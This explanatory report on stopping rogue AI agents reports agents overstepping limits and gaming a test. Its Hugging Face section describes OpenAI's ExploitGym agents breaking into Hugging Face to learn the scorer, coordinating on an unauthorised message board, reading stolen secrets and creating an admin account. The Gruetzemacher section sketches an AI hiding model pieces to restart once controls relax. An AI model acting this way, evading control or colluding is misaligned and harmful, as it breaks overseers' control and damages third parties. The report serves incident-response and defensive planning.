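A self-hosted agent can still plan and delete files after its internet provider disconnects it, as can an agent on an isolated virtual machine. It can also attack other computers on the same office network, because that traffic never passes through the provider. Payments it has already scheduled still go through, and a copy running elsewhere can still use its credentials.

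Disconnecting an agent can make it harder to stop. If the operator manages the server remotely, the block cuts off the operator too, and somebody has to go to the office and switch the machine off. The machine should be off before the provider restores the connection. Otherwise the agent may send everything it prepared while offline, including emails waiting in its outbox.

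## The case for using several layers together

The internet provider can disconnect the self-hosted agent's server, but somebody else has to switch the machine off, and the payment service has to cancel the payments already scheduled. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point about AI in general. "There's not gonna be a single kill switch that can fix all our problems," she told Fox News, according to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. She thinks people could install emergency shutdowns at several layers, each of which would help with some problems. She doesn't expect even the combination to solve everything, because some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction or without anyone in charge.

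Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, is more pessimistic. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping a rogue agent. Another model can replace one that is shut down, so somebody has to stop the harness that runs it, but the harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere.

Defenders can also act outside the model and the harness. A copy of the purchasing agent's harness on an unknown server still needs keys for the supplier and the email service. If those services have revoked the keys, a new model is of little use to it unless it can break in or open new accounts. Combining layers can therefore contain many agents that no single layer would, without anything as drastic as an internet shutdown.

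Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), wants companies to depend less on emergency stops. In an essay published on 23 November 2026, he compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a backup in case the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension fail to keep the driver safe. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he would give an agent at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also called for stress tests of the controls and continuous monitoring. He argued that models are optimisers and will go through any gap in their boundaries, according to TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

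The following week Garman presented a strategy called "Trust in Depth", which includes a new AWS service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). So he is recommending things his company sells, but he is right that limits set in advance make an agent easier to contain. If the purchasing agent has a daily spending limit and can't create new keys, whoever stops it has three credentials to revoke and a limited number of pumps to send back.

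### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework is the most developed attempt to match combinations of measures to different emergencies. It covers catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its measures target what these systems need to keep running, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

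He recommends *circuit-breakers* for accidents. People set these up in advance, and they trigger automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. Circuit-breakers suit cases where agents interact too quickly for people to intervene.

Escalation against an adversary might begin with isolating one system, then move to disrupting networks and shutting down infrastructure, with increasingly senior officials authorising each step. Every measure stays in place until the officials have verified that the threat is gone.

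Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity.

| Class | Scale of the response | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks |
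| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down electricity and production |

Authorities should move to a higher class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as those measures would cause. Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for an imminent loss of human power over the future. He generally opposes triggering them automatically because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

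Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat "essentially resets the clock". In his example, an AI splits its model into pieces, hides them on thousands of consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the model and starts it with instructions the AI wrote beforehand. Nobody has seen an AI do this, and it would be slow and technically difficult. A simpler version, in which a restored backup restarts the agent, could happen to any company. Even after an accident, Gruetzemacher would restart systems in a limited "safe mode" until checks confirm that the threat is gone.

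The three agents compared here would all fall into Class 0, so most of this ladder doesn't apply to them, but two of its principles do. People should lift a measure only when evidence supports it, and a circuit-breaker should disconnect the agent if the breaker fails, as OpenAI's Control Room does when it refuses all requests during an outage.

The framework is weakest on diagnosis. Its users must know whether they face an accident or an adversary, but it doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, and Gruetzemacher calls the distinction between the two kinds of measures underdeveloped. A supplier looking at the fiftieth identical pump order can't tell whether the agent is stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions. A practical answer is to stop the agent automatically whatever the cause, then lift the stop only with the evidence that would be required if an adversary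 were responsible. The first stop should cut off as much of the agent's access as possible at once.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, following a recent executive order. Their central term is the *SI control incident*, in which one or more agents take significant actions without instruction that compromise either the limits an operator has set on a task or the means of human oversight. These limits can be implicit, so an unauthorised payment could count even if the agent hacked nothing.

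According to National Law Review, the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

The agencies want organisations to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, for failures of a control, and for monitors that go down or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. The last of these means that an agent may have to stop because nobody can see what it is doing, even if it is doing nothing wrong. National Law Review lists what should follow an incident:

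- Automatic controls shut down the affected run, and the organisation pauses similar agents.
- The organisation revokes the credentials the agent accessed.
- It rebuilds any environment the agent compromised and removes backdoors and hidden communication channels.
- It preserves the model's weights, the environment and the logs, including records of actions that the controls rejected.
- People verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family.

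The recovery practices give specific steps for acting on Gruetzemacher's warning. Before restarting an agent, the organisation should rebuild it from verified copies and fix or report the flaws it exploited. It should confirm that the monitors, logs, network allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions, and record any remaining risk. Incidents during training need extra care because the recovery could itself teach the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

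In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder, who also objected to the list of monitored layers, praises the agencies' work but says they wrote it for laboratories and neglected the victims. By his count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations he lists was training or testing such an agent at the time.

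Under the practices, laboratories should notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. But the instruction to revoke credentials covers only those "under the organization's control". If an agent has authorised a new app inside a victim's email system, the laboratory can't remove it. The victim has to, and may not know the app exists. Some laboratories have taken months to notify victims, who may by then have no record of what the agent did because they often delete logs after 90 days.

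His two complaints are connected, because an organisation that doesn't monitor which identities and tokens its agents use won't know which ones to revoke. NIST partly addressed this gap on 27 October, when it published ten principles for agent identity. These treat each agent as accountable and separate from the people it works for, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST accepts that current technology can't fully satisfy all ten. It also plans to revise its main incident-response guide and write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

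### Why the order matters

The federal practices list shutdown, revocation and preserving evidence, but doing these in the wrong order can make one of them harder. If the manufacturer shuts down the purchasing agent's machine first, it may lose the only record of tokens the agent obtained for itself. Those tokens still work for anyone who has a copy.

Revoking the credentials first avoids that loss, but jobs already in a queue may still run. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, NIST and CISA concede that tokens checked offline by services can also keep working after revocation. The agencies recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. A company that follows this advice still needs another layer until those tokens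 expire, which may take up to an hour.

If operators cut off inference first, the agent can't make new plans, but its harness keeps running with valid keys and perhaps a second inference provider to try.

Responders should usually start with measures that remove the agent's access without destroying information, and leave destructive measures until later. They should remove anything that lets the agent multiply, such as permission to create keys or rent machines, before removing individual keys and machines. Otherwise the agent can replace them as fast as responders remove them.

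Companies have to do much of the work in advance, because an engineer woken at two in the morning is unlikely to get it right on the spot. Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, tells companies to list the roles, keys, service accounts and delegated tokens that each AI system uses. He also recommends a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

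### An ordered response for the purchasing agent

Suppose that engineer works for the manufacturer, and an alert shows that the purchasing agent has placed fifty identical orders. She doesn't know whether the cause is a bug or a malicious email. She has authority over the server and the company's accounts, and a list of the agent's credentials. She could proceed as follows:

1. *Close the server's network connections,* including those to other machines in the company, and leave only an administrator's connection open. This cuts the harness off from the supplier, the email and accounting services, and every inference provider. It works even on tokens that services would still accept, and it leaves the memory intact.
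2. *Disable the agent's key at the inference provider.* The agent may have started another copy of its harness on a machine that the first step didn't reach. If that copy uses the same key, it now gets no more output, and its failed requests may show the provider where it is running.
3. *Revoke the credentials for the supplier, email and accounting services.* This protects against anyone who copied them, including an attacker. At the accounting service she cancels the refresh token and asks the service to suspend the agent's account, in case it checks access tokens offline.
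4. *Cancel the work that services have already accepted.* She uses a manager's own login to withdraw the pump orders, scheduled payments and emails waiting to go out. She also removes webhooks and any apps the agent authorised. None of the earlier steps affects these.
5. *Copy the memory and disk, then stop the machine and turn off automatic restart.* The closed network makes it fairly safe to leave the machine running during the copy, unless the agent's scripts are deleting files on it.
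6. *Search the copy and the services' logs for credentials and accounts that weren't on the list.* Each one she finds sends her back to steps 3 and 4.
7. *Remove the cause,* such as a malicious email still in the agent's inbox, so that the restart doesn't repeat the incident.
8. *Restart the agent on a rebuilt server with new keys and narrower permissions.* She first replays the fifty orders to check that a limit now stops them, then restores one service at a time. If something goes wrong, she will know which connection to close.

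With colleagues' help, she could carry out the first four steps at the same time, which would also give a resisting agent or an attacker less chance to react. The order also depends on the threat. If a large payment is about to leave the company's account, cancelling it comes first. For the code-maintenance agent, which can rent machines, the first step is to revoke its cloud token.

The supplier can carry out only a small part of this plan. It can revoke its own key, hold the orders and telephone the manufacturer. If nobody answers, revoking the key and holding the orders may still stop the pumps from shipping, but the agent keeps its email and accounting access until the morning.

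### Stand-down drills

The manufacturer can test the plan by running a stand-down drill, which checks whether an agent has really stopped. Homeland Security News Wire argues that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stand down.

It also calls for the drill to cover agents working as a team. When the independent nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those were research systems with reduced safeguards, but a test that stopped one agent at a time would have shown little about how to stop such a group.

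A useful drill would include the leftovers that each layer tends to miss. The manufacturer could build a test version of the purchasing agent with an imitation supplier, then queue an order, schedule a script and start a second copy of the harness on another machine. After one person gives the order to stop, the testers would:

- try every credential from an outside computer
- check that the second copy gets no model output
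- watch whether the imitation supplier ships the queued order
- restart the server to see whether the agent comes back

They should judge the result from the services' own logs, because an agent's report that it has stopped is only a claim.

Many of the problems a drill uncovers may come from people and procedures rather than software. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that participants in joint cybersecurity exercises agree beforehand on what counts as success, because one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects full containment. It also recommends that they record how long each decision took and make somebody responsible for fixing each delay. The same method would work for drills involving AI agents. The drill's main limitation is that testers can plant only the leftovers they have thought of, so passing it is better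 evidence about accidents than about an agent that hides copies of itself.

### Several switches, several owners

Using several layers means relying on several owners, any of whom may be slow to act. FedScoop imagines an exercise in which an analyst detects the use of stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The person responsible for the service wants to know how that would affect operations, and a federal agency has received a warning without the technical details it needs. Agents make it even harder to tell who has authority. IT Brew asks who gets to stop an agent built into a company's business software, the software vendor or the company's chief information officer.

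Two organizations can share responsibility for even one layer. Cloud providers and their customers have to coordinate when they revoke access or respond to stolen tokens, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If that happens, a chain of phone calls between provider and customer is a poor way to begin containment.

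How much this matters depends on whether the layers back one another up or are all needed. The purchasing agent involves five organisations: the manufacturer, the inference provider, the supplier, and the email and accounting services. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of acting within an hour, independently of the others. If any one of them could contain the agent alone, the chance of failing to contain it within the hour would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If containment needed all five, that chance would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

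The real case falls in between. Either the manufacturer or the supplier can stop new pump orders on its own, but a complete clean-up needs all five organisations. The first figure is also too optimistic, because the organisations' failures aren't independent. If the agent opened an account that nobody knows about, all five will miss it.

Relying on outsiders can also fail. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters refused to process the malicious code, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The responders switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. The Alliance concludes that controls run by someone else "fail on someone else's schedule". This is a good reason to start with a step the operator can take alone, such as closing the server's network connections. That keeps the agent from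 continuing to act while the other owners decide on and carry out their parts.

More switches also mean more ways to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If an automatic control disconnects the agent whenever the control itself fails, the agent depends on one more service. A control that is down for 0.1 per cent of the time stops the agent for about nine hours a year, and four that fail at different times stop it for about 35. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of a system than they need to. The manufacturer could limit both problems by automating only the network cut-off, which is easy to reverse, and letting a person decide whether to use the other controls.

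## Which layer takes effect fastest

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent goes rogue overnight and places fifty orders before an alert wakes an engineer. Once at her desk, she has to work out which agent is responsible and whether she can safely cut it off. Closing the server's network connections then takes seconds, and a faster switch would shorten only that step.

The total delay runs from the agent's first unauthorised action to the moment it can no longer act. It has four parts:

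*total delay = detection + identification + decision + time to effect*

Detection lasts until a person notices a problem or a monitoring system flags one. Identification lasts until someone knows what to disable, such as a key, job or machine. The decision lasts until someone with the authority to do so orders the stop. Time to effect runs from that order until the stop takes effect.

Detection takes the same time whichever layer people then use. If the pump supplier doesn't check its orders until Monday, it can't respond before then, whether by revoking a key or by calling an internet provider. The time needed to decide varies a little more, because people hesitate longer over a measure that would also stop legitimate work. The layers differ mainly in what someone has to identify before giving the order and in how long the order then takes to work.

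| Layer | What somebody must identify | Who can usually identify it | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | The agent's credential | The service, from its own logs | Immediate for most API keys, up to an hour or more for some access tokens |
| Inference provider | The agent's job or account | The provider or the operator | The next request, or up to 35 seconds with OpenAI's Control Room |
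| Host | The machine the agent runs on | The operator, or a cloud provider that has an address and a time | Seconds to minutes |
| Operator's network gateway | The same machine | The operator | Seconds |
| Agent's internet provider | The customer's line | The internet provider, if it has an address and a time | Minutes |

An order takes effect within seconds or minutes at every layer, except that access tokens can take longer to stop working because many services check them without contacting the issuer. Control Room can take 35 seconds because it briefly stores permissions.

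For an outsider, the fastest layer depends more on what someone has to identify first than on how quickly each layer takes effect. Revocation on some services takes effect more slowly than any other layer, but the supplier's quickest option is still its own credential check, because it already has the agent's key in its order log. To use any other layer, it has to wait for another company to trace the agent.

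### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example of these delays. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

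METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Two staff members from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the report after six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of it comes from OpenAI.

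Most of the times below come from OpenAI's report and are in UTC. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | Detection and cut-off |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that they needn't stop the run. |
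| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service that distributes software packages. OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet at 00:06. |
| 11 July | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run their first command on its servers at 16:07. |
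| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03 to unusual activity on its own research systems. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them, and OpenAI realises that its agents were probably the intruders. |
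| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining workloads that use the family of models mainly responsible. |

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew which evaluation was causing the trouble and that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The response failed because nobody wanted to use a shutoff switch, so even one that worked instantly would have made no difference.

ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so the responders may have thought that suspicious activity was part of the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after the alert.

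OpenAI acted much faster on 5 July. Its responders opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt package service running at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. The new restrictions blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service on 6 July. But agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations resumed. Revoking the credentials had closed one route, but OpenAI kept running models that would look for another.

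### How Hugging Face stopped the agents first

The last action that Hugging Face could recover came at 14:14 on 13 July, according to its forensic account, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). If that marks the cut-off, the agents had access to Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours, which includes all four parts of the delay.

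Waiting for a person to respond may account for some of the delay. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A language model helped detect the intrusion by sorting through security records. To contain it, Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the route the agents had used to get in.

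Hugging Face did this without knowing which model the agents used or who operated them, because it only had to identify its own credentials and machines. OpenAI could have stopped the models themselves, but it didn't know its agents were the intruders until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered partly by luck that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked the company to replace them, and learned of the connection from its reply (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents used to store files. If the agents had left fewer traces, the two companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

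An agent ID would probably not have sped this up. The agents got into Hugging Face with its users' credentials and sent much of their traffic through other companies' services. They had no reason to attach an ID that pointed back to OpenAI.

A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of Hugging Face's cut-off, because the agents' activity had already fallen. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, from the Italian site noze, gives daily totals from Hugging Face's forensic account. They fell from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, before the cut-off. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why.

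The cut-off also protected only Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents in ExploitGym evaluations were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

### From an alert to a stopped run

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, the agents used stolen credentials to read stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and had read 956 of them by 14:43. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account for itself, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

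OpenAI spent part of this time investigating, so a faster off switch could not have eliminated the whole delay. But stopping everything also took a long time. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the model family. It then found another version of the model still in use, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

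A central register of running jobs would help most with this last stage. In August, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. In September, its staff took about two and a half hours to stop a training run by hand. In November, it announced Control Room, which has a maximum delay of 35 seconds, about 257 times shorter. That comparison overstates the improvement if the two and a half hours included time spent deciding, because the 35 seconds do not.

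Telling the victims can take much longer than stopping the agent. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, nine days after the break-in began, and some laboratories have taken months in other cases. A victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion has no reason to revoke anything until it hears from the laboratory, so the credentials the agent stole may still work even if the laboratory has stopped the agent.

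### What a delay costs

Hugging Face's records make it possible to estimate how much an agent could do during each delay. Schneier quotes a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is a period of 107.8 hours, or about four and a half days, so the average rate was

*17,600 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour.*

The table applies this rate to several delays. Because an average hides bursts, the table also uses the rates on the busiest day and the quietest full day. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from the busiest day, 11 July, and 1,135 from the quietest full day, 10 July.

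| Delay | At the average rate | At the rate on 11 July | At the rate on 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (Control Room's maximum) | 2 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| 1 hour (a token that services check offline) | 163 | 320 | 47 |
| 2.5 hours (the September training run) | 408 | 800 | 118 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (the response on 19 July) | 909 | 1,781 | 263 |

The daily rates are averages too. Agents can write scripts that send hundreds of requests in a second, so a 35-second delay could let through thousands of actions if it coincided with a burst. The total is probably too low, since it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

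Some actions do more harm than others. An agent may spend hours on failed attempts and then copy a database with one command. Whether the agent takes two actions or 163 before it is stopped, the harm depends on whether that command is among them. A short delay makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

The first two delays in the table are maximums. If a permission lasts 35 seconds and the stop order arrives at a random point in that period, the permission has about 17 seconds left on average. A one-hour token has about half an hour left on average, enough for about 82 actions. Comparing one layer's average with another's maximum could therefore double the apparent difference between them.

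A one-hour token is still unacceptable for an agent that can cause serious harm. But the hour starts only when somebody revokes the token. The agents at Hugging Face had been inside for more than two days by then, so even instant revocation would have come after most of their actions.

### When a faster switch is worth having

OpenAI's new procedures give a rough idea of how the four delays might compare in a well-prepared company. An automated monitor reads the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Control Room then takes up to 35 seconds.

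If each step took the maximum time allowed, the whole process would take 60 minutes and 35 seconds. The switch would account for about 1 per cent of that. At the average rate from the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents could take about 165 actions in that time, fewer than two of them after the order to stop. Eliminating Control Room's delay would save less time than receiving the alert one minute earlier.

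The rule about false alarms may be the most useful part of the procedure. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they were sure the alarm was false. This will sometimes stop harmless research, but pausing a research run by mistake has relatively minor consequences. A hospital might reasonably want more evidence before it cuts off an agent that schedules operations.

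OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. However, OpenAI improved its methods for finding such behaviour after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how soon the monitor would notice a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI is putting significantly more computing power into this kind of monitoring so that it can intervene sooner.

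Time to effect becomes much more important if a monitor can trigger a stop by itself, as OpenAI's can during frontier model training. If such a monitor detects a problem within five seconds, a 35-second switch accounts for most of the total delay. Time to effect also matters more for an agent that trades shares or controls machinery, which may cause damage within a few seconds. For these agents, a fresh check on every request is probably justified.

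Shorter-lived tokens are a less useful investment when detection is slow. If nobody reads the purchasing agent's alerts at night, the manufacturer would gain more from a limit on repeated orders, which would stop the agent at the second or third pump without anyone having to detect the problem or respond to it.

### How quickly companies say they can revoke access

Most companies don't have anything like OpenAI's control over its research systems. The agent-management company Gravitee surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain for *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents*, published on 9 November 2026. Only 6 per cent could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Yet 58 per cent had had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, so at least 52 per cent had needed to do this and still couldn't do it within an hour.

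Other answers suggest reasons for the delay. Only 17 per cent gave each agent its own identity, so many of the rest would have trouble working out which credential to revoke. Fewer than one in ten had a named person formally accountable for what agents did, which probably slows the decision to act. In telecommunications, only 21 per cent had a documented process for pausing an agent or revoking its access.

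Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies believe they are unprepared. Its figure also differs sharply from one in *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey by Okta, which sells identity software. Okta found that 26 per cent of companies could revoke an agent's access within minutes, rising to 50 per cent among those it classed as advanced. Only 5 per cent could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all.

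SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a third survey, which found that 32 per cent could both detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means. This is harder than revocation alone, so one would expect a lower figure than Okta's.

The surveys questioned different people and worded their questions differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. One respondent may have been thinking of disabling a single key, and another of finding every account an agent uses. All three surveys also rely on what people believe their companies can do, and a security chief who has never tried to stop an agent may be too optimistic.

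Even by the most favourable figures, about two-thirds of companies cannot stop an agent within minutes. A company can disable an ordinary API key almost immediately once it knows which one to disable, so revocation technology is not to blame for the delay. These companies would probably save more time by giving each agent its own credentials and keeping someone on duty with permission to revoke them than by making revocation itself faster.

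### Timing every layer on the same agent

The published times for the layers aren't directly comparable. Control Room's 35 seconds is OpenAI's own maximum for its research jobs, and the milliseconds NVIDIA claims apply only to violations its hardware detects. Token lifetimes come from documentation, while the 58 hours at Hugging Face include detection. A fair comparison would use timed drills in which responders stop the same agent at each layer in turn.

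The manufacturer could reuse the test agent and imitation supplier from its stand-down drill, putting the agent on a rented server with a hosted model and adding imitation email and accounting services. Every layer would then have something to switch off. The timed drill could work as follows:

1. The agent sends a harmless, numbered request to each service once a second. The services record every request they accept.
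2. At a random time, which may be at night or on a weekend, the agent starts placing repeated orders. The responders don't know in advance when this will happen.
3. The responders may use only one layer in each trial. They revoke the credentials in one, close the provider account in another, and stop the machine or cut its network connection in others.
4. The testers record five times: the first repeated order, the first alert, the moment somebody identifies what to switch off, the order to stop, and the last request that any service accepts.

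The differences between these times give the four parts of the delay. Since the requests are a second apart, the number of the last accepted request would give the time to effect to within about a second. The testers should also keep the services running for at least as long as the longest token lasts, because otherwise they might mistake a minute without activity for a successful stop.

Testers should run many trials of each layer, because the time left before a cached permission or token expires will vary between trials. They should report the slowest result as well as the typical one, since a company can't choose when its agent will go wrong. They should also vary how often the agent acts, so that the results include bursts of activity.

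The trials should also vary who starts the response. In half of them, the manufacturer's engineer, who has a list of the agent's credentials, should notice the problem first. In the other half, it should be somebody at the imitation supplier, who has only a key and a pile of orders. The second half would measure how long it takes to find the right account or machine through another company, a delay that drills inside a single organisation leave out.

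The inference, cloud and internet providers would all have to take part without giving the test special treatment. They may be reluctant because a slow result would embarrass them. A large customer could make participation a condition of its contract, and a regulator could ask for the results.

If most of the delay turned out to come before the order to stop, the companies would know to spend money on monitoring, clear identification and staff who are allowed to act. If services kept accepting requests long after the order, shorter-lived tokens and more frequent checks would be worthwhile.

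## Which layers reach self-hosted open-weight agents

Inference providers, cloud providers and the developer that released the model can't stop a self-hosted agent. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Anyone can keep a copy on a private machine and remove its safeguards. Many honest users want this independence, since no provider can change or take away an open-weight model that a business builds on.

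A licence does not restore a developer's control over a model once its weights are released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026 under a licence that requires some companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, according to TechInformed. The licence's conditions don't apply to internal use. Even if they did, Moonshot could sue an operator who broke them but couldn't switch off the operator's copy.

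### What the agent still depends on

The operator of a self-hosted agent can stop it by unplugging the server, even if the agent has locked them out of the software. An agent that has gone wrong by accident is therefore easy to contain once its operator notices and can get to the machine. Containment is difficult when the operator is absent, doesn't know about the problem or doesn't want to stop the agent.

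Outsiders can do much less with the power supply. An electricity company could disconnect the building, but it would also cut off everyone else there, and it can't easily tell whether the building contains an agent. A server with eight data-centre chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, which would be unusual in a house, but a computer with one gaming card draws less than an electric kettle.

The agent also needs a network connection, which its internet provider can cut once somebody has traced it.

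Finally, the agent depends on services such as email and payments. The providers can refuse to serve it without knowing where it is running, which makes them the most promising layer against an agent that nobody has found.

### What open-weight models can do, and on what hardware

Kimi K3 is among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, but few people could run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 18 chips, which requires three eight-chip servers. Newer chips hold more, but a suitable server still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

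Most people who want an agent that uses Kimi K3 will therefore rent machines or pay a company that already runs the model. A cloud or inference provider can then stop the agent, even though its model is open-weight. The agents that neither can stop are mainly those run by well-funded operators and those that use smaller models.

Smaller models are still capable. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that in about 18 months one such card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June 2026. This is a vendor's guess, but if it is right,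 much stronger agents could run on machines that no cloud provider controls.

Open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability. On cyber tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

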